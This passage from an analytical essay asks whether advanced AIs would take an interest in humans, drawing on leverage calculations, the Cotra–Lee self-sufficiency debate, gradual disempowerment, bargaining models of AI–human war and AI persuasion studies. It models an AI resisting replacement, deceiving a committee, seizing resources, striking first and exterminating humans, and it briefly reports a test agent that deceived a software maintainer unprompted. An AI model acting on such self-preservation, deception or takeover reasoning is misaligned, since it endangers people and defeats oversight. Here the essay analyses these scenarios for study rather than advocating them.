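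The software that runs the agents adds to the problem. Dube and colleagues examined OpenClaw, the framework that most Moltbook agents use, and measured everything one typical agent received before it wrote anything. It received about 25,300 tokens (words or parts of words) of standing material, while a typical post it might reply to had about 200. The standing material included instructions to have opinions, and statements that the agent was "becoming someone" and would wake up fresh each session with only its files for a memory. It is not surprising that agents given this material write so much about memory and identity.

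People write some of this material themselves. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), an agent's owner can use its configuration files to decide what it believes, how it writes and which topics it takes up, though some owners give it more freedom than others. Dube and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 54.8% of Moltbook agents showed signs of human influence. A post that praises or insults humans might express the views of the agent's owner.

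The subjects an agent writes about aren't always the ones it has to understand. Dube and colleagues put most posts about the economy and finance in the category for outside subjects, but the price of a cryptocurrency depends on what people, and perhaps other agents, decide to buy. An agent that predicted the price well might know a great deal about human behaviour without ever mentioning humans, while one that wrote "my human" in every post might know almost nothing about that person. The figures from Moltbook are therefore poor evidence for any of the three positions on whether AI would be interested in humans.

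### Separating control from novelty

An experiment could test the argument from resources more directly by varying who controls something while keeping everyone equally interesting. It could use a room like the one that Kim and colleagues built, with a red sphere and a blue sphere. Each would follow its own rule, and the rules would be equally hard to learn. The agent would need energy to finish a task. The red sphere would give it energy if it asked at the right moment, which the sphere's rule would determine. The blue sphere would respond to requests in the same way, except that it would switch on a useless lamp instead of giving energy.

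The lamp matters because handing out energy also gives the agent something to predict. If the blue sphere had no equally complicated but useless action, the red sphere would be both more powerful and more novel, and nobody could tell whether its power or its novelty had attracted the agent.

The researchers would measure how long the agent watched each sphere, then change one thing at a time. The two simplest theories make different predictions:

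| Situation | If the agent watches whatever helps it get energy | If the agent watches whatever it can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Red controls the energy | Mostly red | Both equally |
| Control of the energy passes to blue | Mostly blue | Both equally |
| The agent gets its own energy supply | No reason to watch either | Both equally |
| Red controls the energy, but both spheres respond at random | No reason to watch either | No lasting interest in either |

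In the last situation, the red sphere would still have leverage, but knowing more about it wouldn't help the agent. If the agent kept watching it, the agent might have learned to watch whoever is in charge, even when that isn't useful. This would be a small example of training turning a useful strategy into a goal.

The researchers could first run the experiment with agents that had never seen any human text. They could then give language models a written version and call the holder of the energy a human, another AI or a vending machine. Suppose a model had 100 questions to spend and asked 60 about a human who controlled the energy, 45 about a machine that controlled it, and 35 about a human who controlled only the lamp. Giving the human control of the energy would have added 25 questions, and calling the holder a human instead of a machine would have added 15. Those 15 would roughly measure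 how much of the model's interest came from its training on human text, or at least from what it had learned to expect of humans.

A language model might recognise the experiment as a test, and its interest in the people running it could then affect what it did. The spheres would also need to follow harder rules for more capable agents, because an agent that could work out both at a glance would hardly watch either, and the researchers couldn't tell which it preferred.

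## How long humans would hold what an AI needs

In the two-sphere experiment, the agent would have no reason to watch the red sphere once the agent had its own energy supply. Humans are in the red sphere's position for now. The argument from dependence holds only as long as AIs would lose a lot by doing without humans.

### Putting a number on leverage

How much leverage people have over an AI depends on two amounts. V is what the thing they hold is worth to the AI, and C is what it would cost the AI to get the same thing, or an equally good substitute, without them. Leverage is whichever is smaller:

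Leverage = min(V, C)

Suppose the astronomers could give telescope time for free to the AI that values it at 100 units. If they refused and the AI could build its own telescope for 90, it would build one and end up with 10 units instead of 100, a loss of 90. If a telescope cost 150 to build, the AI wouldn't build one and would lose the full 100. If better robots cut the building cost to 5, the AI would lose only 5 from a refusal. The astronomers' leverage would then have fallen from 90 to 5, even though they own the same telescope and the AI wants telescope time just as much.

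The AI would also have less reason to find out what they like. In the original example, knowing the committee's preference raised the chance of approval from 50% to 80%. This is what the knowledge is worth if the AI can build a telescope after a refusal:

| Cost of building a telescope | Astronomers' leverage | Expected value without knowing the preference | Expected value when it knows | Worth of knowing |
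|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 90 | 90 | 55 | 82 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 97.5 | 99 | 1.5 |

Knowing the preference makes a refusal 30 percentage points less likely, so in every row that knowledge is worth 30% of the loss a refusal would cause.

C is the cost of the cheapest way to do without the owner, which might be buying from someone else or stealing. An AI might find it easy to break into the observatory's computers but hard to deal with the police afterwards. Courts and police therefore give leverage to many owners who couldn't defend their property themselves.

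Individual humans also have much less leverage than humans as a group. One electrician has very little, because another can do the job, but all the world's electricians together have a lot. An AI could depend completely on humans and still lose almost nothing if any one person refused to help.

### What AIs need people for today

An AI runs on chips, and making chips takes many steps, starting with mining very pure quartz. Much of the knowledge involved isn't written down. The engineers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them.

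People also run the power stations and repair the grid. When the grid fails, a data centre can switch to its own generators, but somebody has to deliver more fuel, usually within days. Construction crews build the data centres, and technicians replace worn-out parts. Others climb telephone poles or go into crawl spaces to fix the cables that connect data centres to everything else.

An AI would also depend on humans for legal permission. A company needs a permit to build a power station, however good its robots are, and the government can refuse to grant one. An AI could build without a permit only if it could ignore the law, which would be hard while people enforced it. Its need for permission could therefore outlast its need for human labour, or end sooner if governments stopped enforcing their rules.

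### When AIs could survive without people

In January 2026, Cotra, in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed tracking when a population of AIs could keep itself going and growing if every human died. It would have to run and repair everything it depends on, from the mines to the data centres. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. She later debated the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

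Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance that they do so within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what limits today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that the AI that controls them limits them more than their hardware does, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make robots useful without much change to the hardware. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is difficult for robots. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days.

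Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on machines that worked well and then spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them is now much bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, and the remaining 1% took far longer than anyone could predict.

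He expects the same problem across the economy. Machines may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the rest. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge would have gone with the people.

Cotra answers that companies can make money by automating what the Taiwanese engineers do, so they may have trained AIs to do it by then. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AIs might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that smart enough AIs would probably find some way to replace people, but thinks it could take decades.

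### Robots and chips in 2026

Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. This growth seems to count against Lee's view, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, which fits Lee's view that a simpler machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a humanoid.

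The report then supposes that humanoids become able to do most manual work and that demand for them soars at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. One constraint is the supply of precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, though suppliers could expand. Robots with the dexterous hands that Lee wants might need three times as many reducers.

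Lee said it would probably take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion reliable robots. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would have made another 100 million by the end of 2033, six years after demand took off. So Lee may be too pessimistic about manufacturing, although few industries that large keep doubling every year. The forecast assumes the robots will be good enough, so it can't be used to judge whether they will be.

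How long each robot lasts also matters. Factories that make 10 million robots a year can keep 100 million working if each one lasts ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasts a week. Repairs would raise the second figure, but people or machines would have to do them. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, so AIs with short-lived robots would still depend heavily on humans.

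Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out the possibility of robots building more robots. That could speed up production considerably, but only after factories had made many capable robots. They estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff. That is a small workforce for so many robots, but the estimate excludes the people who make the parts and supply the power.

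Chips are harder to judge. Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. That gives the people who know how to run chip factories more leverage for now, but also gives companies a stronger reason to automate their work. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but isn't sure automation would provide them. If the main shortage is of knowledge that experts struggle to explain, companies may also struggle to teach it to an AI.

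### Fewer people, each more important

An AI's dependence on people could shrink a great deal before it ended. Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people could disappear today without affecting AIs, and to track how many people AIs still need. She thinks it matters a lot whether that number is a million or a thousand, because an AI that needed only a thousand people might find enough who would help it willingly or under coercion.

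An AI could become more interested in particular people even as it needed fewer of them. When ten million people keep an AI running, it has little reason to learn about any one of them. If it needed only a thousand, and some of those had skills that nobody else had, a single resignation could be a serious problem. The AI would then have good reason to find out who was planning to retire, and to make sure it soon stopped depending on people with rare skills.

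Lee doubts that a thousand people would ever be enough while AIs still needed any. He thinks they would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because so many different jobs require somebody on site. But he accepts that an AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, by instructing people through earpieces and watching through cameras they wore. The workers wouldn't need any expertise, but they would have leverage because they could refuse, and Lee hopes they would. An AI in that position would have to understand what makes people obey.

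### Would AIs always need people?

Some people have argued that AIs will always need humans. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would need people to help them reproduce. This is still true, since people build every data centre, but it stops being true if robots can build them.

In 2012, a researcher collecting arguments of this kind asked for more on an online forum because he had found only two. One was Butler's, and the other came from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do something no machine can. One person pointed out that even if Lucas was right, an AI would rarely need somebody to recognise the truth of an unprovable sentence.

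The replies included two better arguments from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He argued first that it's very hard to get rid of every dependency. This is much like Lee's point about the last 1% of jobs, and it's a good reason to expect the process to take a long time. Vinge also argued that humans would be a kind of backup, because if all the machines disappeared, people would eventually build intelligent ones again. But the new machines might have different goals. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would gain nothing from a backup that produced an AI devoted to making steel, unless it cared about the survival of AIs in general.

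Someone in that discussion also suggested that AIs would study human history for clues about any aliens they might meet. Someone else objected that AIs could learn about other minds by studying themselves or by creating new forms of life.

*Living with AGI*, a more recent forum post, argues that an AI should keep a small human population as caretakers who could improvise repairs after a disaster such as a severe solar flare. A critic replied that sealed systems with plenty of spare parts might be more reliable, because humans bring risks such as political instability. Both could be right at different times, because the caretakers would be most useful to an AI that didn't yet trust its own robots, and less useful as the robots improved.

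In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject all arguments of this kind. They say that humans would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. A person and a chess program together play better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. And if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many AI minds that would be more varied than humans and use less energy.

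These examples are about thinking, where AIs are already strong. A chess program can choose a move without help, but it needs people to keep the electricity on. So the examples are better evidence that an AI would eventually stop needing human advice than that it would soon stop needing human labor. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about a superintelligence that already has good robots, but they don't show how long one without robots would still need people.

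AIs would also go through a period when they could survive without people but would do badly. If losing all human help would cut their output by 80%, humans would still have a lot of leverage. Human labour would stop giving humans leverage only once AIs did just as well without it, as chess programs do now.

### Useful people and people who own things

People can own things even if AIs don't need their work. In 1901, Britain had about 3.25 million horses that pulled carriages and ploughs, but by 1924, after engines had taken over much of that work, it had fewer than two million. Those horses never owned the fields they worked in. Many retired people, by contrast, no longer produce anything but keep their houses and savings because the law protects their property and most people think it should.

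If humans kept their property, AIs would still need human consent to use much of what the AIs wanted. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money would survive even if AIs replaced human labour. Buyers and sellers use prices to judge what is scarce, so prices will probably exist as long as many separate parties trade. Resources would also remain finite, however rich the world became. But money could survive without humans having much of it. If wages disappeared, people who had lived on them would have nothing to offer, unlike those who already owned land or shares.

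Nobody can be sure that property rights would survive, either. A commenter on the forum post *On Owning Galaxies* concedes this but argues that they could. The commenter says that an AI might follow its developer's specification in the spirit the developer intended, much as AIs do now, and wouldn't necessarily redistribute everyone's wealth on its own initiative. The commenter thinks nobody would get anything if AIs turned out to have goals that nobody intended.

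Whether an AI has a reason to study someone therefore depends on both labour and ownership:

| | Humans keep their property and legal authority | Humans lose them |
|---|---|---|
| AIs need human labour | An AI has reason to study workers, owners and officials | It has reason to study workers and what makes them keep working |
| AIs don't need human labour | It has reason to study owners, officials and whoever enforces the law | It has reason to study only people who could cause trouble |

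If humans kept their property but AIs did all the work, an AI might care most about who would stop it from taking what it wanted. If the police and the army were still mostly people, an AI would have to understand those people. But if other AIs did those jobs, an AI considering theft would learn more by studying them than by studying the owner. Human owners would then have leverage because machines protected them, and they could lose it without selling anything if the machines stopped.

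People can also keep owning resources after they lose control of them. Someone with a pension may own a tiny share of thousands of companies without knowing their names, and have almost no say in what any of them does. If AIs managed everyone's investments and voted everyone's shares, humans could still legally own the whole economy, but an AI that wanted something from a company would have no reason to think about the shareholders.

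### How human influence could fade

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control in this way even if no AI tries to take it. They say economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't work without people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Businesses sell people coffee because people have money, which most of them get by doing work that somebody needs.

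If AIs replaced most workers, this connection would weaken. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to those that didn't. As wages fell, a growing share of spending might come from AIs and the firms that ran them, and companies would cater to them. In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

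They expect governments to change for the same reason. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have often given them education and political rights in return. Countries that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar. It might also police its citizens with machines, which are less likely than human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

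The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. This would shift leverage from people to the state, because they would depend on it for income while it would no longer depend on them.

Institutions might hold up better than this. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Voters who saw their influence shrinking could also act while they still had some. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for voters to organise. Norway's government also still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and its army. An AI-run state might not need anyone, and no such state has ever existed.

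*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. If Lee is right and machines still need people for the last 1% of jobs, humans might keep their leverage much longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But their argument doesn't require AIs to replace everyone. A government that got 90% of its revenue from AI companies could neglect most of its citizens even if it still needed a few to repair cables.

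Others object that property rights would last, so owners could still sell, refuse or sue. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit criticises economists for assuming that AI might change some of the numbers in their models but not the basic structure of society. Property rights are part of that structure, and they depend on courts and governments having some reason to uphold them. If that reason disappears, a legal title might eventually be worth little.

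If property rights last, an AI would have reason to be interested in owners and officials for as long as it wanted something they held, even if it no longer needed anyone's labor. If human influence fades, the AI's interest would fade too, though perhaps not steadily. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it began. To do that, its AIs would have to study ordinary people closely, including many who own nothing and whose work nobody needs, for as long as those people could still cause trouble together.

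## Whether interest leads to trade, manipulation or removal

An AI that studied people to predict their behavior could use what it learned to make them a fair offer, deceive them, rob them or avoid them. It might be equally interested in them in each case. Its choice would depend on which option gained it the most for the least effort, and on whether it had any concern for them.

### Four ways to get telescope time

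Suppose the AI values telescope time at 100 units and could buy it for 30. It could also spend 5 trying to talk the committee into giving the time away, with a 50% chance of success. It could seize the telescope and lose 60 units through the resulting trouble with the police. Or it could avoid the astronomers and build its own telescope for 90. The table shows the AI's expected gain from each option, and how the gains change when one fact about the world changes.

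| Option | As described | Persuasion works 90% of the time | Nobody enforces the law, so seizing costs 2 | A telescope costs 5 to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the time | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Talk the committee round | 45 | 85 | 45 | 45 |
| Seize the telescope | 40 | 40 | 98 | 40 |
| Build its own | 10 | 10 | 10 | 95 |

The best option differs in each column, and the astronomers get paid only in the first. In the second, the AI treats them worse, even though it may well understand them better than before.

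The example leaves out what happens afterwards. An AI that lied to the committee would find the next application harder if anyone discovered the lie, so it has more reason to be honest with people it expects to deal with for years.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) thinks humans could benefit from trading with ants but don't because they can't communicate with them. She is responding to a common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't bother to trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase other insects off crops, or carry glue to cracks that nobody can reach. She estimates that food for a million ants costs about $3 a day, and that a colony might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. Humans can't get this work by force, since all they can take from ants is some dirt and a few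 crumbs, and they can't hire ants without a way to tell them what the job is or that it comes with pay. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so that obstacle wouldn't exist.

Even a creature with no skills can offer to leave a place that someone else wants. If people could promise ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. An AI that wanted a particular valley could make a similar offer to the people who lived there.

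Yudkowsky replied that trade with ants would require more than communication. The ants would also have to keep their bargains and do some useful job reliably, and people would have to be unable to build anything that did the job with fewer resources. He thinks a superintelligence would be able to build such replacements for humans. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use captive humans as a source of power. He says real machines wouldn't hire people to pedal generators, because they would have better ways to make electricity, not because they couldn't talk to people.

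Dogs are also a problem for Grace's argument. A dog can learn that it gets a biscuit for doing a trick, so people can communicate with dogs well enough for a simple kind of trade. But people own dogs and have bred them for thousands of years to do what people want. If a dog stars in a film, its owner may earn a lot of money while the dog gets only food.

Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, but she says they could become powerful first. If Lee is right about robots, the gap could be decades. An AI that could defeat an army but couldn't mend a cable would still have a reason to hire electricians. Her point about getting out of the way is a stronger reply to Yudkowsky, because no machine can leave the valley on its inhabitants' behalf. However, the AI would pay them no more than it would cost to drive them out. Some would take the offer as an insult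 and sabotage whatever the AI built, which would make a deal with the whole valley less reliable.

### What comparative advantage promises

Economists have a reason to expect trade even with a partner who is worse at everything: comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply it to AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that an AI's time could become so valuable that the AI would do better to leave less valuable work to humans.

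Suppose an AI and a human worker can each design chips or repair cables:

| | Chip designs per hour | Cable repairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 |
| Human | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it could make five designs in the time it takes to do one repair, while the human could make only half a design in the time a repair takes her. Suppose they agree to trade two designs for each repair. In an hour, the human makes two repairs and receives four designs, instead of the one she could have made herself. The AI saves six minutes, in which it makes ten designs, so it is six ahead after giving her four.

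Ricardo compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides will survive and keep what they own. Suppose the land, food and energy that support this worker could instead run a second copy of the AI at a tenth of full speed, producing ten designs an hour. The AI gains six by trading with her, and would gain at most nine if it gave her half a design per repair, the least she would accept. It would do better to take her resources, unless the losses from taking them exceeded the difference.

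In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives two historical cases where comparative advantage offered no protection. Horses were still sent to the glue factory once there were cars, and Europeans still took Native Americans' land, because the land could be worth more to them than the labour of the people who lived on it.

A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly argues that humans would have a comparative advantage "only in theory" over AIs that can replace them completely and need fewer resources. The reply was that complete replacement is a very big "if", because an AI may beat people at a narrowly defined job without replacing them. For instance, chess programs beat every grandmaster, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters play. But those audiences are human, and an AI that wanted good chess moves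 would have no reason to hire a grandmaster.

So comparative advantage can explain why a powerful AI might trade with people whose property is safe, but it doesn't protect that property. The worker in the example depends on someone being able to deter theft.

### War as a failed bargain

Taking things by force usually brings heavy losses even for the winner, which is why most conflicts don't end in war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a model from political science to ask whether this would hold between humans and AIs of roughly human power. In the model, two sides want larger shares of the same resources. They can agree on a split or fight a war that destroys some of the resources and gives the winner the rest.

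Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting. If they fight, the AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and humans can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than war. Goldstein instead assumes that war destroys part of the total. If it destroyed a fifth, the range would be 0.56 to 0.76.

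The range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting is only as wide as their combined expected losses from fighting. If the AI were certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would accept only a deal that gave it nearly everything. Goldstein leaves AIs that strong out of his analysis because a bargaining model explains little about conflicts as one-sided as a person stepping on an anthill.

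A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9, while humans put it at 0.5. The AI won't accept a share below 0.8, and humans won't offer more than 0.6. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, no war between humans and AIs has ever happened, and AIs may interpret the same evidence very differently than humans do. Many people might also assume that AIs will always be obedient, and so see no need to bargain.

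The two sides can't solve this problem just by telling each other how strong they are, because each would gain by exaggerating. An AI that was still growing might gain by understating its strength, so that nobody tried to stop it.

Bargaining therefore gives an AI a strong reason to be interested in humans. In the original example, an AI that asked for 0.6 when humans would have let it have 0.8 would give up a fifth of the total. Knowing the least that humans would accept could be worth more to the AI than anything else it knew about them. If it knew this, a war that neither side wanted would be less likely, but humans would probably get a worse deal.

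A change in power can ruin a deal even when both sides agree about the odds. If the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 0.7 to 0.95, it can expect 0.85 from fighting, so the most humans can get in a peaceful split falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

Humans might attack an AI if they foresee that it will become strong enough to take everything. Suppose the resources produce one unit a decade for ten decades, and the winner of a war would keep all the later output. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.2 of the total, or two units. If they wait, the AI will be strong enough after the first decade to leave them nothing from then on. Even if it gave them everything produced before then, they would have only one unit, so they do better to attack. A permanent split of 70% for the AI and 30% for humans would give the AI seven units and humans three, one more each than they could expect from war. But the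 AI can't credibly promise to keep to that split, because nothing would force it to do so in the second decade. If the AI foresees the attack, it may strike first.

One of Goldstein's examples of this reasoning is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a weapon. He thinks sudden jumps in AI capabilities, or AIs that improve themselves, could shift power further and faster than has happened between countries. Some disputes would also be about power itself. If humans and an AI disagreed over whether it should have an off switch, whichever side gave in would be weaker in every later dispute, so compromise would be hard.

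Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Countries at war sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in human cities. Among other remedies, he suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. A territory would give AIs something to lose, but it would also give them a place to build power stations and factories that humans didn't control, which could bring on the change in power he fears.

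### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more attractive. Today an AI is its developer's property. If it shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI has good reason to resist, and each side has good reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

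They argue that threatening AIs with legal penalties wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose. A law against shutting AIs down wouldn't help much either, because humans could repeal it later and it would benefit AIs only at humans' expense.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who harm them. A single contract to keep the peace would be useless, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to go to court. But humans and AIs could make billions of small deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for cancer. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future deals.

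Trade could make peace between an AI and humans possible, but only if each side expects the other to stay peaceful. As an invented example, suppose each side gets 3 from peace, 4 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 0 from being attacked while peaceful, and 1 if both attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If trade raises the value of peace to 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack will still attack, because 1 is more than 0.

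These rights would also change which people an AI found it useful to understand. An AI that made money by selling things would have reason to learn what millions of ordinary customers liked, not only what a few officials would approve. If it cheated its customers, a court could fine it, because it would have money to lose.

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that these rights would prevent every catastrophe. They acknowledge the worry that AIs would use contracts to grow more powerful, but think this is less likely to end in harm than it seems. Goldstein's account of war gives some reason to be less confident, since an AI that became rich through honest trade could still upset the balance of power. The scheme also needs courts that can rule against AIs and enforce their rulings. It would probably work best while AIs were capable enough to have a lot to sell but too weak to ignore a judge.

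### Persuasion instead of payment

An AI that can persuade people to hand over what it wants doesn't need money or force. Current systems are already very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AIs and humans argue for British policy proposals in text chats with members of the public. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The AIs still shifted people's agreement by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

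In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

The AIs' advantage in the policy debates seems to have come mostly from how much they wrote. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and readers could hardly tell them apart. An AI with extensive knowledge of a subject may therefore be able to persuade people without taking much interest in them.

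The effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI that raised money had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading matters less if an AI needs only one signature from a resource's owner, because she can't easily take it back if she changes her mind. An AI that needed people's continuing consent would have to keep persuading them.

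The people in these experiments had volunteered and had little to lose. A mine owner with lawyers would probably be harder to persuade. The researchers also told the AIs to persuade people, so the results are evidence of ability rather than motive. The agent that deceived a software maintainer during AISI's test is better evidence about motive, because nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

### Rivals that leave each other alone

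Some people argue from biology that an AI would probably avoid or cooperate with humans even if their goals conflicted. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, although the wolves could easily eat them. The wolves catch rodents there instead, and may keep other predators away. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, but they mostly avoid jellyfish and rarely think about plankton. On this view, greater intelligence doesn't make an attack more likely, because it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier.

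Human coexistence with jellyfish and plankton does show that a stronger species often has better things to do than destroy a weaker one. But living species make coexistence look more common than it is, because the species that were wiped out are missing from the count. Jellyfish and plankton also have little that people want, and animals that lived on good farmland did much worse. If an AI were interested in humans because of the resources they hold, humans would be in a position more like that of the farmland animals than that of the jellyfish.

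Greater ability also need not make every option easier by the same amount. In the telescope example, the AI switched from buying to seizing when seizing became easier and its other options did not. An AI that became good at fighting before building would be dangerous for a time, even if it later had everything it needed in space.

An AI that could get what it wanted elsewhere and didn't want trouble would be inclined to avoid humans. It might put its solar panels in a desert and pay for the land so that nobody objected, though it would still have to know what people would object to. Coexistence can also be closer to ownership, as it is for pet cats, which eat better than wild ones but whose owners decide whether they may breed.

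### What sparing humans would cost

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence with no concern for humans would kill them, even though it could spare the little they need. It could use the energy in living things as well as energy from the Sun. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks getting rid of them would be easier than guarding against that forever.

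Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied with a guess that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He also guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by something "more like a month than a year". A month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years, so the two guesses are consistent if the AI expects to last that long. He thought a powerful AI could also protect itself from human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant pointed out that even several superintelligent police officers for every human would use very little of the AI's resources.

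Christiano argued that because sparing people would take so few resources, even a slight preference could decide whether an AI does so. An AI that valued human survival as much as a billionth of its resources would probably spare people, while one that slightly disliked them might not. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and many other things that don't directly benefit them.

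He still thought billions of people might die if AIs took over, and put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. But he thought other causes were more likely than complete indifference. AIs at war with one another might seize human resources because a few days' head start could decide the war. A weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down. Or an AI might want something that conflicted with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. The first two are close to Goldstein's account of war, in which the danger comes from nearly equal opponents.

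Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He didn't rule out a small future for humanity. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to replace them with a version it preferred. He thought making an AI care even slightly about actual humans was almost as hard as giving it all the right goals. He also thought a single AI might win too quickly for there to be a long fight over resources. He and Christiano therefore disagreed more about whether an AI would want to spare people than about what it would have to give up to do so.

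The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, at about 100 watts per body. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI would still need a reason to give up even that little energy. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you probably don't do it. Yudkowsky compares leaving the Earth its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion, a request Arnault would refuse even though he could easily afford it.

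The 800 gigawatts would also provide very little, since it covers only the energy in people's food. People now use more than twenty times as much in fuel and electricity. Leaving the Earth all its sunlight would mean giving up about 200,000 times as much power as feeding everyone. The AI would have to keep a gap in its solar collectors as the Earth moved round the Sun, and direct the collectors' waste heat away from the Earth. An AI that merely wanted humans to exist might keep them indoors on rations because that would take less energy. Letting them live as they liked would require more, but probably still less than a billionth of the Sun's light.
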